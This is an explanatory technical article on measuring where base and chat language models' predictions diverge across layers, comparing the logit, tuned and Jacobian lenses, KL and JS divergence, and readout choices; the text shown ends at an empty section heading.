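# Where base and chat language models' predictions diverge across layers

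## How a language model builds its next-token prediction, and what chat training changes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers usually train one in two phases. They first train the network on an enormous body of text only to predict what comes next, which produces a base model. They then train it on far less data until it follows instructions and holds conversations, which produces a chat model (papers also call this an "instruct", "instruction-tuned" or "aligned" model). Both models have the same architecture and build their predictions gradually over a few dozen layers, so researchers can run them on the same text and look for the layer where their predictions start to differ.

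The difference is often obvious in the output. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, repeat an example from early work with GPT in which the model was asked to translate "The small dog" into French and wrote "The small dog crossed the road." A chat model should write "Le petit chien". Given the same input, the two models therefore have to differ from the first generated token, which is "The" in one and "Le" in the other.

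### One token position, from bottom to top

A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each token has its own row in an embedding matrix, and in the largest GPT-2 that row is a list of 1,600 numbers (nostalgebraist, 2020, *interpreting GPT*). The row is the starting vector for the token's position in the text. GPT-2 then adds a second vector that encodes that position.

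From here on the vector at this position is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. A layer has two blocks. The attention block forms a weighted mix of information from this position and earlier ones, and it is the only component that carries anything from one position to another. The MLP block (a small two-step network, also called the feed-forward block) works on the one position alone. Write $h_{\ell}$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ for what attention adds and $m_\ell$ for what the MLP adds:

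$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

After all $L$ layers, the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the layers added. Layers don't overwrite earlier content, so a layer can remove it only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some MLP neurons and attention heads do this.

Three steps turn $h_L$ into a prediction. The final normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries (many recent models skip this), divides by their spread, and rescales each entry by a learned factor. Because of the division, the overall length of the vector drops out and only the proportions among its entries count. The unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one column per vocabulary token, then gives each token a score, its logit: the dot product of the normalized vector with that token's column. Softmax finally turns logits $z$ into probabilities:

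$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

With a vocabulary of two tokens, logits of 2.2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. Logits of 12.2 and 10 give the same probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits.

### Why a middle layer can be decoded at all

Two vectors must have the same length to be added, so every block in GPT-2 has to output 1,600 numbers. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this matching lets designers stack layers, from 12 in small models to 96 in the large GPT-3 and more in later models. It also means that the vector after layer 12 is the right size for the unembedding, just like the vector after the last layer. One can therefore normalize the layer-12 vector, multiply it by the unembedding matrix and apply softmax to get a full probability distribution over next tokens, although training doesn't require this.

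That distribution may not mean anything. nostalgebraist imagines a network that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes, except that each layer first rotates the vector in some arbitrary way. All the information would survive, but the unembedding would produce nonsense from every layer except the last. In practice, the "old vector plus a change" form makes this less likely. Each layer leaves the vector unchanged by default, so the coordinates tend to keep their meaning from layer to layer. Developers also usually train with weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones (one change of size 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while ten of size 0.1 add 0.1 in total). In GPT-2, the middle layers did decode to sensible guesses, though the earliest sometimes gave nonsense.

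Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the final logits as a function of the vector at any layer. In the notation above:

$$z = \text{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)\Big)\, W_U$$

Decoding layer $\ell$ directly leaves out the sum of what the remaining layers add. The result is the prediction the network would make if those layers added nothing. The various "lenses" differ in how they account for the missing sum.

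### What post-training does to a base model

Post-training is the collective name for everything between the base model and the chat model. It usually has up to three stages.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the pretraining objective of predicting the next token, but trains the network on instructions paired with good responses. According to *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), the Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2, its open model family, on 939,344 such conversations. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* describes SFT as teaching a question-and-answer format and, often, particular sequences of tokens.

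Preference tuning works on whole responses. People, or another model, see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns from these picks to give each response $o$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,o)$, such that a larger difference in score means a more probable preference. Training then pushes the language model $\pi_\theta$ towards high scores while penalizing distance from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

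$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,o)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

Without the penalty, Jurafsky and Martin warn, the model would typically forget what it learned in pretraining as it chased rewards on a fairly small dataset. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same formula and gets rid of the reward model. One can solve the formula for $r$ in terms of the two language models, and the awkward leftover term cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's. For a preferred response $o_w$ and a rejected one $o_l$, what remains is an ordinary loss:

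$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_l|x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. Minimizing the loss makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, with each measured against its probability under the starting model.

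The third stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the learned score with a check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or code passes its tests. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) took one base model through all three stages in this order, once for a version that writes out its reasoning and once for a version that answers directly. They also applied the third stage straight to the base model. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about 9 days, including time spent on repeated runs and cluster problems.

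None of these stages normally adds, removes or reorders layers. Each adjusts the weights from the previous stage, so layer 17 of the chat model is an adjusted version of layer 17 of the base model, and its coordinates start out with the same meaning. Laubrock relied on this to join the lower layers of one checkpoint (a saved version of a model) to the upper layers of another without an adapter. As a check on the method, Laubrock also swapped only the embedding, or only the final normalization and output layer. These swaps changed d′, a measure of how well the models' answers distinguished two classes of text, by no more than 0.05 in 15 of 16 cases and by at most 0.12 in the other. For those models and judgments, the effect of post-training was therefore almost entirely in the layers, not in the matrices that translate to and from the vocabulary. This supports comparing the two models by decoding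 each through its unembedding.

The tokenizer usually carries over too. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which reran the OLMo 2 post-training recipe, found that its SFT models had the same tokenizer files as the released DPO model. If a developer adds tokens for the chat template (the special markers and role labels that wrap a conversation), the chat model's vocabulary is slightly larger, and the comparison can use only the tokens both models share.

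Some base models have already been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in the later part of Olmo 3's base training to prepare the model for post-training. The objective was still next-token prediction, but if such a base model differs only slightly from its chat version, its earlier training on this data may be part of the reason.

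### How far apart are two predictions?

Comparing only the top token of each model throws away most of the information, so studies usually compare whole distributions. The common measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the same quantity that serves as the penalty in RLHF:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

It is the average, over tokens drawn from $p$, of the log of how many times more probable the token is under $p$ than under $q$. It is zero when the distributions agree and has no upper limit. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence first takes the midpoint $m = (p+q)/2$ and then averages the KL divergence of each distribution from it:

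$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

Suppose the vocabulary holds only "The" and "Le". The base model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the chat model 0.5 and 0.5, and the midpoint is 0.7 and 0.3. KL from base to chat is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$. The other values follow in the same way:

| Measure | Nats | Bits |
|---|---|---|
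| KL(base ‖ chat) | 0.368 | 0.531 |
| KL(chat ‖ base) | 0.511 | 0.737 |
| JS(base, chat) | 0.102 | 0.147 |

The unit is nats with natural logarithms and bits with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The literature uses both, so values from different papers may need converting before they are compared. Belrose and colleagues give the bias of their lenses in bits, while *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026), a study of six base-chat pairs, reports KL in nats.

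KL also depends on the order of the two distributions, as the table shows, and this has misled people. nostalgebraist measured each GPT-2 layer against the final output, saw a huge jump right after the input, and took this to mean that the network discards its input at once. Readers suggested measuring from the input instead. The jump was still there but far smaller, and nostalgebraist conceded that it had been wrong to picture a path with distances along it, since KL is not a distance.

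JS is the same in both directions and cannot exceed 0.693 nats (one bit). The cap matters when the models confidently disagree. If the chat model gave "The" only 0.001 and "Le" 0.999, KL(base ‖ chat) would rise from 0.37 to 5.9 nats, while JS would rise from 0.10 to 0.52. A few large disagreements can therefore account for most of an average KL over thousands of positions, but they have less effect on an average JS.

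### The question, and what an answer would be worth

To find the depth at which the base model and the chat model begin to predict different next tokens for the same text, we can decode a distribution from every layer of both models, compare the two at each layer, and see where the divergence becomes substantial. The training objectives don't determine this depth. Every loss described above depends on the output probabilities, and even the KL penalty constrains only the output, so gradient descent can make the required change at any depth.

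Where the base and chat models' predictions diverge bears on an older dispute about what post-training does. According to the "superficial alignment hypothesis" of 2023, a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining, and post-training mainly teaches it the format and style of its responses. A late split would seem to fit this hypothesis, since both models would process "Translate to French: The small dog" alike through most layers, and only the last layers would turn the result into a continuation in the base model and a reply in the chat model. An early split would suggest that post-training changed how the network processes the input.

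Neither inference necessarily holds. Elhage and colleagues found that the unembedding interacts mostly with a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest for layers to pass information to one another. For example, post-training might change only layer 3, so that it marks instructions in one of those other dimensions. Layer 28, unchanged from the base model, might then respond to the mark by making "Le" more likely. The two models' decoded predictions would agree up to layer 27 and diverge at layer 28, even though only layer 3's weights had changed.

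Laubrock's results give empirical support for this possibility. The models had to judge whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states separated the texts well both before and after post-training, but the models' own answers were poor and on average became worse. Post-training had therefore mainly changed how the models turned what they represented into an answer. In the two model families where Laubrock joined lower and upper layers from different checkpoints, this change came from the early layers, although turning representations into answers might seem to be the role of the last layers. These measurements concern final answers, not decoded predictions at each layer, so they show where a cause can lie but not where the predictions would diverge. Zhou found the strongest effects when exchanging late MLP blocks, but similarly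 warns that late changes in the predictions can still depend on what earlier layers computed, and that the late blocks are not a self-contained module for following instructions.

If the lowest layers decode to nonsense in both models, a large divergence there may only mean that the two models produce different nonsense. Even a real early difference may not reach the output, because later layers can cancel it.

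## Choosing a lens to read predictions from the middle of the network

Lenses that decode layer $\ell$ differ in how they account for what the remaining layers would have added. The logit lens (2020) leaves it out. The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023) replaces it with a correction learned from the model's final output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., July 2026), from Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens, which uses the average linear effect of the later layers.

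All of them finish with the model's own last steps: final normalization, unembedding and softmax. Together these steps form the readout, $R$:

$$R(x) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{Norm}(x)\,W_U\big)$$

| Lens | Prediction at layer $\ell$ | Fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | $R(h_\ell)$ | None |
| Tuned lens | $R(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$ | Gradient descent on about 65 million tokens |
| Jacobian lens | $R(J_\ell h_\ell)$ | Average of derivatives over up to 1,000 short texts |

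Each layer has its own square matrices $A_\ell$ and $J_\ell$ and its own vector $b_\ell$. Both newer lenses become the logit lens if the matrix is the identity and there is no added vector.

### The logit lens

The logit lens needs only the model's weights and adds one multiplication by the unembedding matrix per layer and position. nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* gives an example of a sensible wrong guess from GPT-2. After text ending in "GPT-3, an aut", the top prediction at an earlier layer was "oreceptor", and at later layers it was the correct "oregressive".

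A token can also appear late in the lens even though the network has had the information all along. In another of nostalgebraist's examples, the phrase "when people say plasma" was about to occur for the second time. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked first only in the very last layers. Some trace of it must have been in the network, at this position or an earlier one, well before the lens showed it.

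The lens worked less well on the next generation of open models. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from GPT-Neo, an open imitation of GPT-3. He then tried running the model's last layer on the middle vector before the readout, but Belrose and colleagues found that this only partly helped. On BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, both from 2022, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the current input token, which is rarely a plausible next token.

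Belrose and colleagues also measured the lens's bias. They averaged each token's probability over many positions, once for the lens and once for the final layer, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was 4 to 5 bits in most layers. The same measure between the final outputs of the Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters was only 0.0068 bits.

They give several reasons for these failures. The later layers' additions need not average to zero, and if those layers add much the same vector for every input, the logit lens is off by that vector at every layer below them. A few dimensions of the residual stream also have enormous variance and are unevenly distributed over the layers. Finally, the way the dimensions vary together drifts with depth and often changes sharply at the last layer, so the readout may decode vectors from earlier layers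 incorrectly.

The specific figures come from older models, but the weakness in early layers persists. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) applied the lens to four models, the newest of which was Llama 3 8B. The lens's top guesses in early layers were mostly tokens outside the thousand most frequent. Nearly the whole vocabulary lies outside that thousand, so arbitrary picks would give a similar result. The lens is more useful in later layers. Gurnee and colleagues, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, call it "quite useful in practice", and it agreed closely with their own lens in the last several layers. When comparing a base model with its chat version, a late divergence under the logit lens is therefore more trustworthy than an early one.

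### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues first replaced the missing additions with a constant vector $b_\ell$, which takes care of whatever the later layers add on average. They then added the matrix $A_\ell$ to translate from the coordinates of layer $\ell$ to those of the last layer. They call the pair a translator. The model itself stays frozen while gradient descent adjusts the translator to minimize

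$$\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,R(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the next token in the text, so training doesn't reward the lens for learning patterns in language that the model hasn't learned. Each $A_\ell$ starts as the identity, so training begins from the logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, and a full set of translators takes under an hour to train on a machine with eight A40 GPUs. For the largest GPT-2, $A_\ell$ has 1,600 × 1,600 entries, about 2.6 million. Learning a new unembedding for each layer would require 80 million entries per layer, and Belrose and colleagues found that this trained more slowly and often gave worse results.

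The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and gave usable predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. "Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also tested whether the lens relied on the same features as the model. It searched for the directions in the residual stream whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed the same directions from the model and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89.

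A trained lens can also add something of its own, and two disputes about it bear on base-chat comparisons.

With the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found that more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B came from the ten most frequent tokens, such as "the", compared with about a third at the output. They conclude that early layers make statistical guesses, which later layers refine. But the lens itself might produce this pattern. The KL loss weights every token by its probability in the final output, so frequent tokens dominate the loss, and the lens's translator might learn to handle only those.

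To test this, they compared the average probability of each token under the lens with its average in the final output. The two matched, so the lens wasn't giving frequent tokens extra probability overall. They also cut the contribution of "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000 and retrained the translators, but "the" was still the second most common top guess in early layers. They add that a bias in the loss should show up at every layer, since all translators are trained with the same loss, whereas frequent tokens dominate only in early layers.

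This is decent evidence that the lens isn't limited to frequent tokens, but the pattern could also arise if a layer holds almost nothing that a linear map can use to predict the next token. The translator could then do no better than output the model's average prediction every time, with "the" or a comma at the top. The averages would match, and the pattern would fade with depth as the layers came to hold more usable information. The retraining test changed the weight of only one token, and a constant vector that raises the other frequent tokens might well raise "the" too.

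Gurnee and colleagues found a very similar result in Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the network, $A_\ell$ was effectively the identity, and once they removed $b_\ell$, the tuned lens gave almost the same predictions as the logit lens. Its whole advantage in those layers therefore came from a constant that doesn't depend on the input. Gupta and colleagues studied different models, so this doesn't refute their findings. Still, it is safer to treat an early tuned-lens prediction as possibly just the model's average output. If so, comparing the early layers of a base model and a chat model, each through its own tuned lens, largely compares two averages, and we can learn little about those layers from the size of the divergence.

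The other dispute is over what the tuned lens leaves out. Gurnee and colleagues object that it skips intermediate steps and goes straight to the final answer. In one of their examples, the model has to work out "Mars" before it can answer "red". The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but word fragments below 58% of the depth. The tuned lens's top prediction was "red" from 38% of the depth onward. On six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step, the tuned lens recovered that step least often. It recovered almost nothing in the two sets where the next token was just a full stop or a line break.

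The tuned lens is trained to anticipate the final output, which is a serious defect for someone who wants to know what the network is computing. It is less clearly a defect for someone who wants to know when the next-token prediction takes shape. By the measures Gurnee and colleagues used, the tuned lens was the best predictor of the final output at every depth. Still, if its predictions for a base model and a chat model diverge at layer 12, the result should be described as showing that the difference in outputs can be predicted from that layer with a trained map, not that the network has already computed the difference.

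### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens starts from a question about cause and effect: if one nudges the vector at layer $\ell$, how does the vector at the last layer move? For small nudges the answer is a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, in which entry $(i,j)$ gives the change in entry $i$ of the final vector per unit change in entry $j$ of the earlier one. This matrix is different for every text and position, so Gurnee and colleagues average it:

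$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the nudge, and $t' \ge t$ is the position where we measure its effect. If the later layers left the vector unchanged, the derivative would be the identity and the result would be the logit lens.

Fitting the lens requires no training loop. The model processes a text, and each backward pass of backpropagation (the standard procedure for computing derivatives through a network) then yields one row of every layer's Jacobian. A model with a 1,600-dimensional residual stream therefore needs 1,600 backward passes per text, though these can run in batches. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens of pretraining-like text, but lenses fitted on as few as 10 texts recovered intermediate steps better than both older lenses. For Sonnet 4.5, they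 differentiated the second-to-last layer's output instead of the last layer's, because including the last layer sometimes made the results noisier.

They also tested whether the directions the Jacobian lens finds affect the model's output. On questions that need several steps, removing the lens's direction for the intermediate step changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the logit or tuned lens's direction. This supports using the Jacobian lens to study what a network computes. They used it to find middle-layer differences between a base model and its chat version that next-token predictions don't show.

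However, it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, with a higher KL to the final output than even the logit lens through most of the network. This may be partly because it averages over effects on all later positions, so a high score for a word can mean that the vector makes the model more likely to use the word a few sentences later. It also has no constant term, so it leaves out whatever the later layers add regardless of the input. Gurnee and colleagues regard the poor prediction as an advantage, which is reasonable for their purpose, but it makes the lens a poor primary tool for finding where two models' next-token predictions diverge.

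The lens also has limits that apply to any use. The results are noisy in about the first third of the network, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether this comes from the model or the lens. Concepts without a single-token name show up in pieces, such as "prompt" and "injection" for prompt injection.

The averaging has a cost too. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. Take a direction that raises the score of "yes" by 1 in half of all texts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. It matters in every text, but its average effect is zero, and the lens ignores it. They show that the strength with which the lens responds to a direction $v$ is a product:

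$$\|J_\ell v\| = \rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v)$$

$a$ is the average size of the direction's effect. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across contexts ($\rho_c$) and across later token positions ($\rho_\tau$). A direction can therefore score high while accounting for very little of the variation in the residual stream, which fits what Gurnee and colleagues observed. Ostrow and colleagues also dispute an earlier interpretation of the lens as an approximate least-squares fit of the output. The derivation behind that interpretation assumes that hidden states are Gaussian, but in transformers they have heavy tails and extreme outliers.

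The choice of texts may matter for a chat model. If post-training gave some direction a strong effect only inside conversations, averaging over ordinary web text would dilute that effect. Gurnee and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from changing the distribution of texts, but they tested how well the lens worked in general, not how well it picked up such directions.

### One lens for both models, or one each?

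The choice of lens can change the size of a base-chat difference without changing its direction. Zhou measured how far late-layer predictions were from the same model's final prediction, at positions where the base and chat models' final predictions were about equally confident. Late-layer predictions were further away in chat models than in base models, by 0.425 nats under the logit lens and 0.762 nats under the tuned lens. Zhou calls tuned-lens curves "estimators" and reports the logit lens alongside them, which is good practice.

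Fitting a separate lens on each model can create a divergence at layers where the models don't differ. Suppose that chat training changed only the last layer, so that the chat model begins its answers with "Sure". Up to that layer, both models compute identical vectors. If the vector at layer 10 encodes that the text is a question, a tuned lens fitted on the chat model learns to turn it into "Sure". One fitted on the base model learns to turn the same vector into whatever the base model tends to write, so the comparison shows a divergence at layer 10. The Jacobian lens has the same problem, since $J_{10}$ is the average derivative of all later layers, including the changed one.

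Using one translator and one readout for both models rules this out, because identical vectors then give identical predictions. But a translator fitted on the base model may decode the chat model's vectors incorrectly. Belrose and colleagues tested this by fitting translators on LLaMA 13B and applying them to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it in 2023. They kept Vicuna's own unembedding and compared the results with those from translators fitted on Vicuna. On RedPajama, an open copy of LLaMA's training data, the transferred lens's KL to Vicuna's final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of the lens fitted on Vicuna. On Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless conversations, there was no significant difference. The transferred lens also did far better than the logit lens.

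They concluded that fine-tuning hardly affects the representations the lens uses. The figure for conversations supports this, but 0.3 bits per byte isn't negligible here. English text has roughly four bytes per token, so this is about 1.2 bits, or 0.8 nats, per token, as much as the whole difference between base and chat models that Zhou found with the tuned lens. The worst layer may not be a late one, and the result covers only one pair of models. Models with long preference tuning and reinforcement learning may have moved further from their base.

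A reasonable procedure is to fit translators on both models and apply each set to both, which adds at most an hour of training. If a divergence appears under both the base model's translators and the chat model's, the two models' vectors differ in a way that affects predictions. If it appears only when each model has its own translators, the lenses are probably responsible. The logit lens avoids this problem because it has nothing to fit, so it is worth running too, at least for late layers.

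### Whose normalization and unembedding?

Even the logit lens leaves one choice, because chat training may have changed the readout. A model with two dimensions and two tokens is enough to show the effect. The vector at some layer is (1, 1) in both models. In the base model the tokens' unembedding vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so both logits are 1 and the prediction is 50/50. Chat training has stretched the first token's vector to (1.5, 0). The logits become 1.5 and 1, and the prediction is 62/38. The KL divergence is 0.03 nats, although the hidden states are the same. (Normalization that only divides by the root mean square leaves (1, 1) as it is.)

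Comparing each model through its own readout can also show no divergence when their hidden states differ. Suppose the chat model's vector is (2, 3), which normalizes to about (0.78, 1.18). The chat model's readout makes both logits 1.18, so its prediction is 50/50, the same as the base model's.

| Base and chat vectors | Own readouts | Base readout for both | Chat readout for both |
|---|---|---|---|
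| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 0.031 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) and (2, 3) | 0 | 0.019 | 0.030 |

*KL(base ‖ chat) in nats.*

A line of algebra accounts for all of this. Let $n$ and $n'$ be the normalized vectors of the base and the chat model, and $W$ and $W'$ their unembeddings, with the learned factors of the normalization multiplied in. The logits then differ by

$$n'W' - nW = (n'-n)\,W \;+\; n\,(W'-W) \;+\; (n'-n)(W'-W)$$

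The first term comes from the changed vector, the second from the changed readout, and the third appears only when both have changed. For the first token in the second row of the table, the terms are −0.22, +0.50 and −0.11. They add up to +0.18, the same change as for the second token, so the probabilities stay the same. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how the unembedding develops during pretraining, treats the readout as part of what is being measured and notes that swapping it isolates only one of the three terms. The third term is also why the two shared readouts in the table give different sizes.

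Chat training changes the readout by varying amounts, and exchanging the readout made little difference to the final answers for the pairs that Laubrock tested. But Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that tokens that occurred more often had longer unembedding vectors early in OLMo-1B's training. This trend reversed above about 10,000 occurrences. Post-training makes some tokens much more common, so it could plausibly change the lengths of their vectors too.

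Lopardo and colleagues also studied models that use a single matrix for both embedding and unembedding, as the Qwen3 models up to 4 billion parameters do. In such a model, stretching a token's vector also changes the network's input, and exchanging the readout removes only the effect on the output. The tuned lens also fits these models less well in early layers. At the input of OLMo-1B, the lens's prediction was about 9.2 bits from the final output in a version with one shared matrix and 7.0 bits in a version with two, although the versions also had somewhat different training data. A base model and its chat version normally have the same arrangement, so this doesn't affect comparisons within a pair, but it makes early-layer values unreliable for ranking Qwen3-4B against OLMo 2.

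The logit lens and the Jacobian lens don't reveal changes in the hidden vector's length at any layer, because normalization removes it. The tuned lens can respond to length, but only because it adds a constant before normalizing. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that multiplying the final vector of a 1.4-billion-parameter model by a range of factors just before the readout left the model's loss flat. Length still affects later layers, since adding a vector of a given size turns a long hidden vector less than a short one. Comparisons of two models' hidden states should therefore record the lengths separately.

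The right readout depends on the claim. A description of what each model would predict if it stopped at a given layer should use that model's own readout. Only this choice makes the curve end, at the last layer, at the divergence between the two models' real outputs. A claim that the layers themselves differ needs a shared readout, because any divergence must then come from the vectors. Both the base model's readout and the chat model's should ideally be tried as the shared one, as *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) does when swapping layers between models.

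Locating the layer where two models' predictions diverge requires comparing the models with both their own readouts and a shared readout. If the models diverge from the first layer under their own readouts but only from layer 20 under a shared one, the earlier divergence comes from differences between the readouts, and layer 20 is the better estimate of where the hidden states begin to favour different tokens. If they diverge only under a shared readout, the chat model's vectors and readout have changed together, and the difference has not yet affected its predictions.

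## Measuring divergence layer by layer and naming the point where it starts

Once a lens has decoded a distribution $p_\ell$ from every layer of both models, there are two distances to measure, and they are easy to confuse. One is the distance between the two models at the same layer:

$$D_\ell = \text{KL}\big(p_\ell^{\text{chat}}\,\|\,p_\ell^{\text{base}}\big)$$

The other is the distance between a layer's prediction and the final prediction of the same model, which Zhou calls the convergence gap:

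$$C_\ell = \text{KL}\big(p_\ell\,\|\,p_L\big)$$

$D_\ell$ measures how much the two models' decoded predictions differ at layer $\ell$, and the divergence point is the first layer where $D_\ell$ exceeds a stated threshold. The convergence gap, $C_\ell$, measures how far one model's prediction at layer $\ell$ is from that same model's final prediction, so it doesn't determine the divergence point.

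### One curve, several divergence points

Suppose a user asks for something that a 32-layer chat model usually refuses. The vocabulary has three tokens, "Sorry", "Sure" and "The", and the invented probabilities below are in that order. Divergences are in nats.

| Layer | Base | Chat | KL(chat ‖ base) | KL(base ‖ chat) | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | .30, .30, .40 | .30, .30, .40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
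| 16 | .25, .35, .40 | .35, .25, .40 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.008 |
| 24 | .10, .50, .40 | .55, .15, .30 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| 32 | .02, .78, .20 | .95, .02, .03 | 3.54 | 3.16 | 0.55 |

With a threshold of 0.01 nats on KL(chat ‖ base), the divergence point is layer 16. With a threshold of 0.5 nats, it is layer 24, which is also where the models' top tokens first differ. With a threshold of half the final divergence, or 1.77 nats, it is layer 32. The same data would therefore support reporting that the models diverge halfway up the network or only at the very end.

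The choice of measure can also change the layer where divergence appears to start. At a threshold of 0.6 nats, KL(chat ‖ base) gives layer 24 and KL(base ‖ chat) gives layer 32. At a threshold of 0.01, KL gives layer 16 and JS gives layer 24. A study should therefore show the whole curve, and state the threshold and the order of the two distributions whenever it names a layer. Zhou likewise uses thresholds only to summarize a curve.

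It also helps to try several thresholds. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) did this when measuring how deeply a system prompt changes a model's hidden states. The ranking of the models barely changed as the similarity threshold moved from 0.90 to 0.99 (the rank correlation between any two thresholds was above 0.95). This is good evidence that one model changes more deeply than another, but the layer where each model crosses the threshold can still change with the threshold.

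Noise in the early layers can briefly push $D_\ell$ over the threshold, for example at layer 2. Requiring $D_\ell$ to stay above the threshold in all later layers keeps such a spike from being counted as the divergence point. A relative threshold also fails where the models end up agreeing. If the final divergence is 0.002 nats, half of it is 0.001, and almost any noise exceeds that. Such positions have no meaningful divergence point and are better counted separately.

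A divergence point also reveals little about what causes the divergence. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) compared one model's predictions under two prompt formats, for a question whose answer is 9.8. At layer 25 of 32, the token "9" had a probability of 22.2% in the simple format. In the question-and-answer format it had 0.3%, and the top token was "both", at 36.5%. The paper identifies layer 25 as the divergence point but raises the question of whether this layer causes the error or is only where it first becomes visible, which the lens alone can't determine.

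### Distance from a model's own final prediction

In the same example, the convergence gap behaves quite differently from the distance between the models:

| Layer | Distance between models | Convergence gap, chat | Convergence gap, base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.034 | 1.32 | 0.63 |
| 24 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 32 | 3.54 | 0 | 0 |

The convergence gap is always zero at the last layer, even though the distance between the models is largest there in this example. At layer 8 the two models' predictions are identical, yet the chat model's gap is nearly twice the base model's, purely because its final prediction is different. A larger gap in the chat model therefore doesn't show that the models differ at that layer. Conversely, if one model settled on "Sorry" at layer 10 and the other on "Sure", both gaps would be near zero from then on, even though the predictions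 were completely different.

Part of the difference at layer 8 comes from the chat model's greater final confidence. Zhou's comparison controls for this by matching positions on the final prediction's top probability, its entropy (how spread out the distribution is) and the top token's lead over the second. This is a strong control, but equally confident final predictions can still be at different distances from a layer's prediction. Suppose both models have (.20, .50, .30) at some layer, and the base model ends at (.02, .95, .03) and the chat model at (.95, .02, .03). The final predictions are equally sharp, but the gaps are 0.83 nats for the base model and 1.99 for the chat model, because only the chat model's top token changes after that layer.

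Zhou therefore adds two measures that don't use the final prediction: the JS divergence between neighbouring layers of the same model, and the number of times the top token still changes in later layers. Both show change at the layers where it occurs, and in Zhou's model pairs their results were consistent with the convergence gap.

The order of the distributions matters here too. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), a study of protein models, measures $\text{KL}(p_L\,\|\,p_\ell)$, the reverse of Zhou's order. For the chat model at layer 24, this would give 0.41 nats instead of 0.69. Zhou's order gives a much larger divergence when a layer assigns probability to tokens that the final prediction almost rules out. Nearly all of the 0.69 comes from "The", whose probability falls from 0.30 at layer 24 to 0.03 at the final layer.

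### Top tokens and ranks

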